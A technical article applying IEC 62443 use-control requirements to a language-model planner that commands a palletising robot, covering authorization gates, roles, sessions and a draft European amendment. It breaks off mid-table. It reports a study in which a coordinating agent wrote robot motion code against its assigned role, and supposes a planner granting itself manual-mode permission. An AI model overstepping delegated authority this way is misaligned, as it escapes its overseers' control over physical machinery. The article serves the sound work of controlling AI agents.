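# IEC 62443 use control applied to an AI planner that commands a robot

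## The planner, the robot and the IEC 62443 standards

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial automation and control systems, which are the computers, networks and software that run production lines, power plants and waterworks. The series groups its technical demands under seven foundational requirements. The second, use control (FR 2), requires a control system to enforce each authenticated user's privileges and monitor how the user exercises them. Users include software processes as well as people. An AI planner is a software process, usually built on a language model, that turns a task into commands for a robot. Applying use control to a planner means deciding which commands, parameter values and operating modes it may use, and what blocks the rest.

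### What a planner sends to a robot

A planner takes an instruction in ordinary language and a description of the robot's state and surroundings, and produces output that a machine can execute. The form of that output differs widely between systems, which affects how hard it is to check for security. For example, a named command with two numbers is much easier to inspect than a page of newly written code.

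The narrowest output a planner can give is a call to a stored program. *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for mobile robots with arms, gives its language model the mission goal, the robot's position, the object it is holding, the task rules and a list of available skills. The model returns a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of a skill name (navigate, approach, grasp, deliver, verify) and typed arguments, and never produces actuator commands. A deterministic validator then checks the skill names, argument types, object references and the robot's carrying capacity, among other things. The system commits only the next valid step and records its outcome before continuing. *SkillComposer* (2026) similarly represents programs as a series of function names and argument values in the JSON text format, so that software can easily check them against the robot's programming interface before execution.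 A planner that selects from a library cannot carry out a task whose skill is missing from it, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

Other planners send a motion target, which is a position and orientation for the gripper, often with a speed. The robot controller, the industrial computer that executes motion commands and stores the robot's programs and settings, then chooses the path. A planner may also set a parameter, such as the mass of the load or a speed limit. The new value can stay in effect after the command ends and affect later commands, including those of other users. A planner may also request a mode change, such as from automatic to manual operation, in which a person steers the arm from a hand-held device, usually at reduced speed.

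At the wide end of the range, the planner writes whole programs. The reason, according to *Physical AI*, is that code allows loops, conditions that depend on what the robot perceives, and numerical parameters, none of which a plain list of skills offers. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a language model working with a Franka Panda arm first lists the available functions and queries the robot's state, then defines its own new building blocks, and finally submits a short program that calls them. Generated code can still be restricted. *IMR-LLM* (2026) produces programs for industrial cells with several robots, and every executable statement at the lowest level comes from a library of finished skills, such as moving to a position or starting an external device.

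Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, gave their software far more freedom. On a physical sorting workstation with a small robot arm, a conveyor and a camera, agents built on a language model installed the necessary libraries, wrote the sorting logic and deployed it on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The deployed program then ran by fixed rules, without a model choosing each movement. In a design like this, the planner's decisive action is transferring the program, and afterwards there would be almost no individual commands from the planner to check.

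### The example cell

In this example, a palletising arm lifts boxes of up to 12 kg from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet at up to 1.5 m/s. The figures are illustrative. The planner runs on an industrial PC and sends its commands to an authorization gate, software that checks each command and either forwards it to the robot controller or refuses it. A separate safety controller, a safety-rated device with its own sensors, stops or limits the robot regardless of the commands the robot controller has received. A person uses the operator panel to start and stop the cell, select the mode and acknowledge faults.

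In normal operation, a box arrives and the planner calls a stored program, place_box, with pallet position 14, a load of 11 kg and a speed of 1.2 m/s. The gate checks the call against its permission table, which lists the commands, parameter ranges and modes allowed for each role. The call is within the planner's ranges, so the gate forwards it to the robot controller, which computes a path and drives the motors. Throughout the movement, the safety controller monitors the guard door and the speed of the arm, independently of the planner and the gate.

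### How the standards are organised

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the IEC 62443 series jointly with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to IEC's overview, the parts fall into four groups: general concepts, policies and procedures, systems, and components. The series began in industrial automation, and the energy sector has since adopted it. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), the American edition of the part on components, is written for asset owners, system integrators, product suppliers and authorities that verify compliance. For the palletising cell, the factory is the asset owner and the engineering firm that assembles the cell is the integrator. The robot's manufacturer and the company that sells the planner are both product suppliers.

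Two parts contain most of the technical requirements. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets system requirements (SRs) for a whole control system. Part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), sets component requirements (CRs) for individual products. The CRs derive from the SRs, and requirements with matching numbers cover the same subject, such as authorization enforcement in SR 2.1 and CR 2.1. Part 4-2 defines four types of component. The planner and the gate would count as software applications, and the industrial PC as a host device. The robot controller and the safety controller would count as embedded devices, which are special-purpose devices that directly monitor or control an industrial process. The network switch between them would count as a network device.

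Both parts follow the same seven foundational requirements. The descriptions below condense those in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to part 4-2 that is open for comment and not in force. The examples apply the requirements to the palletising cell.

| Foundational requirement | What it demands | In the palletising cell |
|---|---|---|
| FR 1, identification and authentication control | Identify and authenticate all users before they gain access | The gate verifies the planner's certificate |
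| FR 2, use control | Enforce the privileges of authenticated users and monitor their use | The gate refuses a command outside the planner's role |
| FR 3, system integrity | Protect against unauthorized manipulation or modification | The robot controller rejects an altered palletising program |
| FR 4, data confidentiality | Prevent unauthorized disclosure of data in storage and in transit | Encryption protects passwords and order data |
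| FR 5, restricted data flow | Divide networks into segments and limit unnecessary flows | The planner's PC can reach the gate but not the safety controller |
| FR 6, timely response to events | Notify the proper authority of violations, supply evidence and take corrective action | A run of refused commands raises an alarm |
| FR 7, resource availability | Keep essential functions available under degradation or denial of service | A flood of planner requests leaves the operator panel working |

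A product's security level (SL), graded from 0 to 4, determines how much it must do under each heading. Many base requirements have numbered additions, called requirement enhancements (REs), which usually apply only at the higher levels. PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)*, documentation from the controller manufacturer Phoenix Contact, shows how this works for information confidentiality. Level 1 requires only the base requirement, SR 4.1. Levels 2 and 3 add the first enhancement, and level 4 also adds the second.

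The levels correspond to the strength of a potential adversary. Level 0 imposes no requirements, and level 1 addresses casual or coincidental misuse. In the CENELEC draft, level 2 concerns entities "using simple means with low resources, generic skills and low motivation". Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to control systems. Level 4 assumes extended resources and high motivation. An owner can set a different level for each foundational requirement. In the example from IEC's overview, (2,2,2,0,1,1,0), the second figure is the level for use control, and the fourth sets no requirements for confidentiality.

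A security level can describe three different things, and confusing them leads people to overestimate how well a system is protected. The capability level (SL-C) is the protection that a product or system can provide when properly configured. The target level (SL-T) is the protection that the owner's risk assessment calls for in a given zone, which is a group of assets with common security needs. The achieved level (SL-A) is the protection that the installation actually provides. Part 4-2 deals only with capability. For example, a robot controller may have a capability level of 3 for use control in a cell where the factory has set a target of 2. If the integrator runs the planner under the administrator's account to save time, the achieved level may well fall short of the target, even though the controller's certificate is still accurate.

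In the opposite case, where a product is too weak for its target, a recognised remedy is a compensating countermeasure, which replaces or supplements the missing capability. In one of ISA's examples, a programmable logic controller cannot meet an owner's access control requirements, so the supplier puts a firewall in front of it and sells the two as one system. The authorization gate in the palletising cell can serve the same purpose for a robot controller whose own permissions are too coarse.

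### Authentication, authorization and safety

Authentication verifies who sent a command. If a maintenance laptop on the plant network sends a place_box call in the planner's name, it does not have the planner's private key, so the gate rejects the call even if the movement would have been harmless.

Authorization means deciding whether an identified user may perform the requested operation. If the planner requests manual mode, the gate refuses even when the planner is correctly identified, because its role does not include changing modes. A validator like the one in *ADM-Planner* performs a related but different check, that a call is well formed and that the robot can carry it out. A planner's call to start a maintenance program could pass that check and still lie outside the planner's role.

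Whether the motion is safe is a matter of functional safety. *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (Belliardi, 2026) cites IEC's definition of functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". Suppose the planner sends a permitted call, for a permitted box at a permitted speed, just as a technician opens the guard door. Authentication and authorization both succeed, but the motion is dangerous, so the safety controller has to stop the arm. Conversely, a slow movement with an empty gripper may be quite safe even if the sender had no right to command it.

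The separation is not complete, because a security breach can disable a safety function. The technical specification IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) covers threats that could leave a machine's safety-related control system unable to maintain safe operation, including those that exploit weaknesses in other parts of the machine. In the palletising cell, one such threat would be an attacker who takes over the planner's PC and reaches the safety controller's settings from there.

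### A software user that the standard did not foresee

A planner can be a user under IEC 62443. ISA defines least privilege as giving "humans, software processes or devices" the fewest privileges consistent with their duties. CR 2.1 and its enhancements turn this principle into requirements for components. So a planner needs its own identity and set of privileges, much as an operator does.

The committees did not have language-model planners in mind when they wrote part 3-3, published in 2013, and part 4-2, published in 2019. The dated examples of mobile code (programs that pass from one device to another and run there without explicit installation) include Flash animations and Shockwave movies. A typical software user of that period, such as a server that collects production data, performed a fixed set of operations, whereas a planner built on a language model can produce different commands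 from the same input.

Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, but gives his own opinions. He holds that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current standards, but thinks they fit it badly because classical security relies on roles, which agents can change, and because incidents may not be reproducible and auditing may not be possible. The claim about auditing seems too strong for a cell with a gate, because the gate can record every command it receives and every decision it makes, though this record would not explain why the model chose a command. New editions of parts 3-3 and 4-2 are in preparation, as is a separate series on industrial agents, IEC 63718. Belliardi thinks security standards for manufacturing that relies heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding work on functional safety, and further behind.

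The security levels also fit a planner awkwardly. They grade an adversary by means, resources, skills and motivation, but a planner that issues a wrong command may have considerable skill and no hostile motive. ISA's term "inside attack" fits better, because it covers an entity that has authorized access to a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the access did not approve. Yet ISA defines an attack as an attempt to compromise the system, and a planner can exceed its role without attempting to compromise anything. On the sorting workstation of Liu and colleagues, the coordinating agent wrote robot motion code itself, although its instructions assigned robot operations to another agent. It delegated the work only after an explicit reminder. Liu and colleagues treat the enforcement of delegated authority "at the point of action" as an open research problem, and in the palletising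 cell the gate is that point.

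## What the standard requires for software users

IEC 62443 calls a gate's refusal of a command authorization enforcement. SR 2.1 covers this for whole systems and CR 2.1 for single components. Each has a base requirement and four enhancements, which take effect at the same security levels in both. Some sentences apply to all users and others only to people, so how much of the text applies to a planner depends on small differences in wording.

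In part 4-2, ISA illustrates the check with role-based access control. The system verifies the user's identity and looks up the user's roles and the privileges that go with them. It executes the operation if a privilege covers it and rejects it otherwise. A supplier may also base decisions on individual identities or on rules, and may enforce them with access control lists, access control matrices or cryptography.

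The table gives the requirements by security level. Each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Security level | Provision | CR 2.1, for a component | SR 2.1, for a whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Base requirement | Enforce authorization for all identified and authenticated users, based on their responsibilities | Enforce the authorizations of human users, in support of segregation of duties and least privilege |
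| SL 2 | RE (1), all users | Enforce authorization for all users, based on their responsibilities and least privilege | Extend the base requirement to software processes and devices |
| SL 2 | RE (2), permission mapping to roles | Let an authorized role define and change which permissions each role has, for all human users | The same, for an authorized user or role |
| SL 3 | RE (3), supervisor override | Support a manual override by a supervisor for a configurable time or sequence of events | The same, with the override applying to the current authorizations of human users |
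| SL 4 | RE (4), dual approval | Support dual approval for actions that can seriously affect the industrial process | The same |

CR 2.1 is one of several requirements under FR 2. A component that provides everything in its column must still meet the other FR 2 requirements, such as those on sessions and audit records, before its supplier can claim level 4 for use control.

### Software users at security level 1

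In the version given by The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1*, the base requirement of SR 2.1 is that the system must be able to enforce the authorizations "assigned to all human users". The stated purpose is to support least privilege and segregation of duties (dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it alone). The requirement extends to software processes only with RE (1), at SL 2.

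The base requirement of CR 2.1 looks broader, because it covers all identified and authenticated users, and the standard counts software processes as users. At SL 1 the difference may disappear in practice, because CR 1.2, the component requirement on identifying software processes and devices, starts at SL 2. A robot controller at SL 1 may therefore have no identified and authenticated software users. A controller with passwords for people and an open network port for programs could arguably satisfy both base requirements.

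Suppose the palletising cell has such a controller and no gate. The operator logs in at the panel and can start the cell, stop it and select the mode. The controller blocks the operator from editing a stored program or changing the mass of the load, as the base requirement of SR 2.1 demands. The planner connects through the network port, where the controller applies no roles. It can call place_box and anything else the interface offers. It might start a maintenance program, set the load to 2 kg while the arm is carrying 11 kg, raise a speed limit that applies to later commands, or request manual mode. The system meets SR 2.1 at its level, but the planner has more power over the robot than the person supervising it.

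Some limits remain even at SL 1. The mobile code requirement applies from that level, so a controller that accepts such code must offer some control over programs the planner transfers to it. The safety controller still stops the arm when the guard door opens. An owner may also install a gate at any level, although SL 1 does not require one.

The typical planner error is a wrong command with no intent behind it. The closest match is SL 1, the level for casual or coincidental misuse. But SR 2.1 does not cover software at SL 1, though it does at every higher level. An owner who chose a level based only on intent would therefore choose the one that restricts the planner least.

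An integrator might try to close the gap by letting the planner log in with the operator's account. The base requirement of SR 2.1 would then apply to the account, and the controller would deny the planner any action it denies the operator. But the planner would also gain the operator's privileges, including mode selection and fault acknowledgement, which it does not need for stacking boxes.

*The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), an industry paper, argues that commercial off-the-shelf components should meet at least SL 2. One benefit it lists is being able to tailor human role definitions to a site's operations, which limits unnecessary access by insiders. The case seems stronger for a cell with a planner than for one that only people operate, because both parts of the standard first extend authorization to software at SL 2.

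### Least privilege and granularity

RE (1) of CR 2.1 drops the base requirement's qualification "identified and authenticated" and adds least privilege to the user's responsibilities as a basis for the decision. Responsibilities alone can justify very wide rights. For example, a planner responsible for palletising could receive a general production role with forty functions when it uses only one. Under least privilege, it should have access only to that function.

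Under least privilege, a user should have only the privileges its duties require. According to a note to ISA's definition, industrial systems commonly implement this principle as a set of roles. A role is a "set of connected behaviors, privileges and obligations" that an owner can assign to a user or group of users (people, software processes or devices). The privileges to perform particular operations belong to the role, and a user gets them by holding it.

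Both definitions transfer to a planner only in part. Least privilege has no absolute measure because the privileges a planner needs depend on its duties. If the factory gives the planner the duty of stacking boxes from conveyor 2 on the pallet, it needs few privileges, perhaps one stored program and a few readings. If the duty is to do whatever the shift leader types, the planner needs access to nearly everything a shift leader might reasonably want, and the principle excludes very little. How much the principle restricts the planner therefore depends on how its duty is described, which the standard leaves to the owner. An owner who bought a planner for its versatility will be tempted to describe the duty broadly.

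The obligations in a role are even harder to carry over to a planner. An operator's role may include the obligation to look into the cell before restarting it, and the factory can train the operator to do this and discipline them if they don't. The integrator can give a planner the same obligation as an instruction, but an authorization mechanism doesn't make the planner follow it. To get the same effect, the integrator has to turn the obligation into a condition that other software or a sensor checks.

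A rule outside FR 2 governs how finely a product divides its privileges. Part 4-2 opens with four common component security constraints (CCSCs), which apply across all the requirements. Under CCSC 3, components must, "when required and appropriate", enable the system to enforce least privilege. Each component must offer permissions fine enough, and a role mapping flexible enough, to support this. It must also make individual accountability available where required.

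A note makes the requirement much less precise. The granularity depends on the type of device, and the product's documentation should define it. A robot controller that offers only "run programs", "edit programs" and "administer" could therefore conform if its manufacturer considers these permissions sufficient for such a device and documents them. The manufacturer has to make that judgment long before anyone decides what a planner will do in a particular factory. Such a controller cannot allow place_box and refuse the maintenance program, because "run programs" covers both. A buyer learns a controller's granularity from its manual, since two controllers with the same capability level may differ greatly in this respect.

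MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques against industrial systems, gives more specific advice. Its page *Authorization Enforcement* recommends that field controllers allow only certain users, such as engineers and field technicians, to change programs, preferably through roles. It also recommends that every programming interface that can execute operations require proper authorization, and that users have access only to the calls they need. It recommends physical mechanisms, such as keys, to prevent unauthorized changes of operating mode.

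In the palletising cell, MITRE's advice would allow the planner to call place_box but not the call that starts maintenance. A key switch would prevent the planner from changing modes, whatever its role. But permission to make a call does not limit the values sent with it, so the same permission covers place_box at 1.2 m/s and at 5 m/s. The example actions in ISA's rationale for use control are even broader: reading or writing data, downloading programs and setting configurations. Under that classification, setting the load to 11 kg and setting it to 2 kg are both writing data.

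### Roles that the owner can redefine

RE (2) gives the owner some influence over granularity. From SL 2, a component must let an authorized role decide which permissions each role has, either directly or through a compensating security mechanism. Without this, the owner must choose among the manufacturer's built-in roles, which are unlikely to include one for a palletising planner.

A note to the enhancement recommends against limiting roles to fixed nested hierarchies, where each role has all the privileges of the one below it. ISA gives the example of a system administrator, who should not necessarily have an operator's privileges. Nesting would be a particular problem with a planner. Suppose that only programmers may send a load value, and that the programmer role includes the operator role. To let the planner report that a box weighs 11 kg, the owner would also have to let it edit programs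 and acknowledge faults. If the owner can map permissions to roles freely, they can create a role that may only set a load and call place_box.

The requirement itself, however, covers "all human users". Only a second note says that the enhancement should also apply to software processes and devices, and in the drafting rules that ISA follows, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. A supplier could therefore offer editable roles for people and a single fixed role for every program that connects, and still reasonably claim to meet RE (2). RE (1) would require the controller to enforce authorization for the planner, but the fixed role might grant far more permissions than the planner needs. Least privilege in RE (1) and sufficient granularity in CCSC 3 both count against this design, though a supplier could answer that the documentation defines the granularity.

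RE (2) also does not specify who may hold the authorized role that edits the mapping. A software process can hold a role, and the enhancement does not exclude one here. A planner with this role could grant itself permission for manual mode and then request it, and each step would pass the authorization check. Under the accompanying guidance, however, "only qualified and authorized individuals" should use components to initiate changes, including upgrades and modifications, and "individuals" most naturally means people. An owner would be wise to treat this guidance as a firm rule for the permission mapping, even though it is not a numbered requirement.

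### Override and dual approval

RE (3) and RE (4) add a human decision to authorization. Neither was written for supervising an AI system, though RE (3) is easy to misread as if it were.

At SL 3 a component must support a supervisor's manual override "for a configurable time or sequence of events". The override temporarily widens what a person may do. In the note's example, a supervisor enables an operator to act quickly in unusual conditions without closing the session and opening another with higher privileges. SR 2.1 is clearer because it applies the override to the current authorizations of human users. The note also describes overriding automated mechanisms in emergencies and other serious events, which might suggest a supervisor overruling a planner. However, the enhancement does not require a means of withdrawing a planner's privileges.

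At SL 4 a component must support dual approval "when action can result in serious impact on the industrial process". ISA recommends reserving dual approval for actions that demand a very high level of confidence, such as changing a set point of a critical process. A set point is a target value that controls one or more actions within the control system. Dual approval is unsuitable where an immediate response is needed to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown.

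Each place_box call contains a speed, so a planner produces set points all the time, and nobody could usefully approve each one twice. The owner would have to pick out the few actions with serious consequences, such as raising the speed limit for the whole cell or replacing a stored program. The enhancement also does not require both approvals to come from people. Two planners built on the same model, or a planner and a program that repeats its output, might satisfy the wording while adding little of the confidence the note calls for.

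### Who assigns the privileges

CR 2.1 states what a component must provide or support. According to ISA's rationale for FR 2, asset owners and system integrators have to assign each user, group or role the privileges that define its authorized use of the component. For the palletising cell, the manufacturer supplies a controller that can refuse a mode change, and the integrator decides whether the planner's role includes mode changes.

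The same division applies to part 3-3. Its American edition, published by ISA, states that the goal is a common minimum set of requirements for progressively stricter security levels, and that it is not detailed enough to design a complete security architecture. System integrators and product suppliers do that work and are free to make their own choices. No table in either part therefore lists the robot commands that a software user may invoke. Two factories can install the same controller, and its capability level will be the same in both even if one lets its planner run only a single stored program and the other gives its planner full access.

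ISA allows an embedded device to rely on a system-wide authentication and authorization service and still meet the requirements. If a component can meet a requirement only with the help of an external countermeasure, CCSC 2 requires its documentation to describe that countermeasure. An integrator who puts a gate in front of a robot controller may therefore make the cell considerably more secure without changing the controller's own rating, because the manufacturer's documentation does not describe the gate.

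According to suppliers' own tables, products differ in how much of CR 2.1 they meet themselves. WinCC OA, a software package for supervising industrial plants, is documented as meeting the base requirement, RE (1) and RE (2) within the component. Supervisor override and dual approval are both marked "Fail". On this requirement alone, the package reaches SL 2, and a plant that needs two approvals for a critical change would have to arrange them outside the package.

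The drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive claims less. For CR 2.1 at SL 1, its table *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)* refers to two recommended compensatory measures at system level. A planner that could reach such a drive directly would bypass those measures, so for a low-level device, the arrangement of the surrounding system may matter more than the device's own roles.

### Conditions on a privilege

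Under ISA's rationale for FR 2, privileges can vary with the time of day or date, the location, and how the user gains access. The owner of the palletising cell could let the planner run the robot only during staffed shifts, only from the industrial PC in the locked cabinet, and only through the gate. The location condition would still exclude a laptop in the office if someone copied the planner's credentials to it.

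The rationale also mentions "mixed modes", meaning that some resources of a component need strong protection and others do not. The term does not refer to a robot's manual and automatic modes. In the cell, the load and speed settings would justify restrictive privileges, while many users could safely read the arm's position. Use control also covers data at rest, so the stored palletising programs need protection even when nobody is running them.

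Neither the rationale for FR 2 nor CR 2.1 with its enhancements makes a privilege depend on the current task or the physical state of the machine, which are the conditions a robot cell needs most. An integrator might want to allow place_box only while an order is open, a box is in the gripper, and the stated load matches the reading from the scale under the conveyor. If a planner called place_box twice for the same box, this rule would block the second call. Conditions on time, location and means of access would allow it, because the planner has the right role and is using the right computer at a permitted hour.

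The "sequence of events" in RE (3) is the closest thing to a condition of this kind, but it determines how long a supervisor's override lasts. Under RE (4), the consequences of an action determine only whether it needs two approvals. The definition of least privilege connects duties to tasks, but owners normally assign duties for months, not for the few seconds that a robot holds a box.

A supplier can go further than the standard requires. ISA's list of policy types includes rule-based policies, and a rule can refer to an open order or a sensor reading. A product conforms to CR 2.1 with or without such rules, so a buyer can't determine from a certificate of conformity whether the controller can tie a permission to the state of the robot.

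### The European draft amendment

A draft European amendment to part 4-2 would change several of these provisions. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, wrote the February 2026 draft to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of products with digital elements. If the EU cites the finished amendment in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The amendment's wording on software users could therefore matter to any manufacturer that sells robot controllers in Europe.

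CENELEC's draft deletes CCSC 3, and with it the separate duty to offer sufficiently fine permissions and a sufficiently flexible mapping to roles. The rewritten CR 2.1 contains no equivalent sentence. The draft keeps the definition of least privilege and the phrase "assigned responsibilities and least privilege" in RE (1). The old duty was vague, but a buyer could cite it when a controller offered only three privileges. Under the draft, the buyer would have to argue that such a controller cannot enforce least privilege at all.

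The draft's largest addition is an evaluation method. For each requirement, the draft specifies when it applies, which documents the evaluator should receive, and what the component must do to pass. The acceptance criteria in CR 2.1 are narrower than the requirements they are meant to test.

| Provision in the draft | Users covered by the requirement | Users named in the acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
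| Base requirement, SL 1 | All identified and authenticated users | Human users |
| RE (1), SL 2 | All users | Human users |
| RE (2), SL 2 | Human users | Human users |
| RE (3), SL 3 | No type of user named | No type of user named |
| RE (4), SL 4 | No type of user named | No type of user named |

The base requirement appears to be deliberately restricted to human users. The draft applies it to each capability for identifying and authenticating human users, and the recommended documents describe authorization for human users only. This makes CR 2.1 consistent with SR 2.1, which covers human users first and adds software users at SL 2.

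The same explanation does not work for RE (1). Its title names humans, software processes and devices, its guidance covers software, and it applies to every authentication capability of the component. The recommended documents include a description of authorization for all three types of user. Only the acceptance criterion for SL 2, repeated for SL 3 and SL 4, is limited to "each identified and authenticated human user". Most likely, somebody copied the sentence from the base requirement, added least privilege and forgot to include software processes and devices. The drafters did name software elsewhere when they meant it, as in the acceptance criteria for mobile code, which cover transfers by a "human, software process or device".

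If this wording remains, an evaluator who follows the criterion literally could pass a robot controller at SL 2 that checks every person's authorization but lets any connected program take any action. No criterion under CR 2.1 would require a test with a software user at any level. A careful evaluator might still reject the controller, because the requirement itself covers all users and the manufacturer's description would reveal the omission. But evaluators work to deadlines, and a manufacturer could reply that its product had passed the test as written.

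The changes to RE (2) also weaken the provisions for software users. The draft drops the note that recommended applying editable roles to software processes and devices, and the enhancement now covers the same users as the base requirement, namely human users. The draft also softens the advice against nested hierarchies to a remark that roles are typically not limited to them. A manufacturer that offered one fixed role for all programs would have less to explain under the draft than it does today.

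The draft loosens one restriction on software. Under the existing guidance, only qualified and authorized individuals should initiate changes to components, including upgrades. In CENELEC's version, "only authorized users (humans, software processes and devices)" should initiate them. This fits present practice, in which servers install updates without a technician at the keyboard. It also removes the passage that an owner could most easily have cited against a planner that rewrites a robot's stored programs. Under the new guidance, agents like those of Liu and colleagues, which wrote and deployed the control program of a sorting workstation, could initiate such changes as long as somebody had authorized them.

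Under the draft, RE (4) would require dual approval for actions with a serious impact on "essential functions" instead of on the industrial process. Essential functions are those that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment, including the operator's ability to view and manipulate it. Disabling the operator panel would therefore clearly need a second approval. If the planner changed the stacking pattern and the cell spent a night building pallets that collapse in the lorry, the loss to the factory would be serious. But that change might not need a second approval, because the robot would have remained available and under control throughout.

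All of this may still change, since the draft is marked "subject to change without notice". The catalogue of iTeh Standards, which sells standards documents, lists it as unpublished and gives 8 August 2027 as the publication date. The public enquiry closed on 5 June 2026, and the results have gone to the responsible committee. National committees have therefore had a chance to object to the acceptance criterion for RE (1), which deleting one word would correct.

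## Identity, sessions, generated programs and audit records

The gate can apply the planner's role only after it has established that a command comes from the planner. Part 4-2 covers this check in CR 1.2, under FR 1. Other requirements govern how a connection ends, which programs a planner may transfer and what record its actions leave. In three cases, a requirement starts to apply to software at a higher security level than it does to people.

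| Capability | People | Software processes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | SL 1 | SL 2 |
| Unique identification | SL 2 | SL 3 |
| Proof of who took an action | SL 1 | SL 4 |

### When a planner must prove its identity

CR 1.2 applies from SL 2, where a component must be able to identify itself and authenticate to any other component. From SL 3, it must be able to do so uniquely. If the factory runs three copies of the planner that share one gate, all three may present the same certificate at SL 2, so the gate can verify only that a command came from one of them. At SL 3, each copy must be able to present its own certificate, which lets the owner block a faulty copy and leave the other two running.

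In ISA's edition, CR 1.2 requires the planner and the robot controller to be able to prove their identities to each other, but it does not expressly require either to check the other's proof. The guidance only recommends authenticating all software and devices for all access. A supplier could therefore argue that a robot controller meets CR 1.2 if it presents a valid certificate of its own, even if it accepts commands from any program that connects. CENELEC's draft amendment would also require each component to identify and authenticate the components that communicate with it, either by itself or through a supporting measure such as a gate.

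Proof of identity can be weak. Besides passwords and tokens, ISA accepts physical or logical location as a means of authentication. A robot controller that recognises the planner by its network address is using logical location, so every other program on the same industrial PC also has the planner's identity. A cryptographic key is better, provided that other programs can't read it. For critical, long-lived symmetric keys, where both sides hold the same secret, part 4-2 requires hardware protection only at SL 3 and above.

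### Borrowed and shared accounts

An integrator can avoid setting up a separate identity for the planner by running it inside the operator software, under the logged-in user's account. CR 1.2 allows for applications that run in the context of a human user, whose identification may then form part of the application's identification to other components. ISA describes this as an addition to the application's own identity. But if the operator software passes on only the person's account, the robot controller can't distinguish the planner from the person.

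For example, a shift leader logs in at 6:00 with a password and a card. At 10:40 the planner, working in that session, changes the load setting to 2 kg while the arm is carrying 11 kg. The controller applies the shift leader's privileges and records the shift leader's name. The card and password proved who was at the panel at 6:00, but not who or what changed the setting. If the shift leader logs out for lunch, the planner loses its connection halfway through a pallet, so people have a reason to leave the session open.

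CR 2.5, which applies from SL 1, requires a human user interface to lock after a configurable period of inactivity. If the planner works through a shift leader's open session and the product counts the planner's commands as activity, the panel may never lock, and anyone who walks past can use the shift leader's account. If the panel does lock, only a person can unlock it, so the planner may have to wait. CENELEC's draft adds that anyone other than the session's owner needs the same or higher permissions to unlock it.

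A shared service account causes different problems. Suppose the planner, a backup script and a data collector all use one account. The account needs every privilege that any of them needs, so the planner gains the backup script's right to read all stored programs. The owner cannot block the planner without blocking the backups, or tell from the log which of the three acted. A person who can log in to the account may also lock the planner out by mistyping the password too often. ISA warns that interactive logins to an account for critical services can lead to denial of service or other abuse.

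The guidance to CR 1.2 allows group identities where several devices function as a single group. ISA's example is a set of devices that jointly carry out a protection function and exchange messages with the whole group, commonly using shared accounts or keys. A planner and a backup script have no such common function. ISA's guidance on symmetric keys is also stricter, describing this form of authentication as secure only if nobody but the two parties has the secret and each party proving its identity has a different secret.

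An owner whose product supports unique identification can still put everything on one account. It is better to share the role and keep the identities separate. For example, three copies of the planner can each have their own certificate and all hold the role of palletising planner. CENELEC's draft explicitly mentions this combination. The draft also omits the provision for applications running in a person's context, so at SL 2 a planner sold as a separate component would have to authenticate itself on each interface to other components, regardless of who had logged in.

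### Sessions without a natural end

ISA defines a session as a semi-permanent, interactive exchange between components, typically with a clear start and end. A planner might keep a session open for months, whereas an operator's session ends with the shift at the latest.

CR 2.6 requires components at SL 2 and above to provide a means of terminating remote sessions. In ISA's edition, a session is remote when it crosses a zone boundary. The robot controller therefore need not be able to end the planner's session if the planner's PC is in the same zone, but the requirement applies if the planner runs in a supplier's data centre. CENELEC's draft replaces the zone boundary with the component's own trusted boundary, which would probably make the planner's session remote even when its PC is next to the robot.

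CR 2.6 lists three ways to end a session: a timeout after inactivity, manual termination by a local authority, and manual termination by the user who started it. A timeout does little to restrict a planner that calls place_box every twelve seconds, and it may disconnect one that is correctly waiting for boxes over a weekend. Termination by a local authority is more useful because the shift leader could end the session from the panel. But the requirement joins the three methods with "or", so a product that offers only a timeout may conform. The draft omits the local authority and lets any authorized user, including a software process, end the session.

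The guidance allows two exceptions. An owner may limit the requirement to monitoring and maintenance sessions if a risk assessment supports it. A component may also block termination if the session is part of an essential function. A planner that drives production could fall under either exception, but it is also the planner a shift leader is most likely to want to disconnect.

Once disconnected, the planner can log in again a second later with a valid certificate unless the owner has disabled its account. It cannot resume the same session, because CR 3.8, also from SL 2, requires the component to be able to invalidate the old session identifier. CR 2.6 does not determine what the arm does after the disconnection. If the robot controller has already started place_box, the movement may well continue to the end, so anyone who needs the arm to stop should use the emergency stop.

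From SL 3, CR 2.7 requires a component to be able to limit the number of concurrent sessions per interface for any given user. ISA explains that too many sessions could exhaust the component's resources. If several copies of a planner are running, the effect of the limit depends on whether they share an identity. If three copies share an account with a limit of three, a forgotten test copy can take the place of a production copy. If each copy has its own certificate and a limit of one, the gate can refuse a second login with the same certificate, which might come from someone who has copied the key. The total number of planners is then unlimited, because each new identity has its own session limit.

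CR 2.7 limits the number of sessions, but several agents may share one. A coordinating agent like the one on Liu and colleagues' sorting workstation could collect other agents' commands and send them all in a single session. The limit also doesn't determine which planner controls the arm. Two copies of a planner, each with a valid session, could both call place_box for position 14, and the second box would land on the first. To prevent this, the integrator needs a rule that reserves the arm for one planner at a time, which CR 2.7 does not require.

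### Planner-written programs as mobile code

If a program written by the planner counts as mobile code, Part 4-2's rules apply to its transfer to the robot controller. The current definition of mobile code in ISA's edition is narrower than the one in CENELEC's draft.

| | Current part 4-2 | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A program | Code or a script |
| How it arrives | Transferred between assets | Loaded, transferred or entered from a source outside the component |
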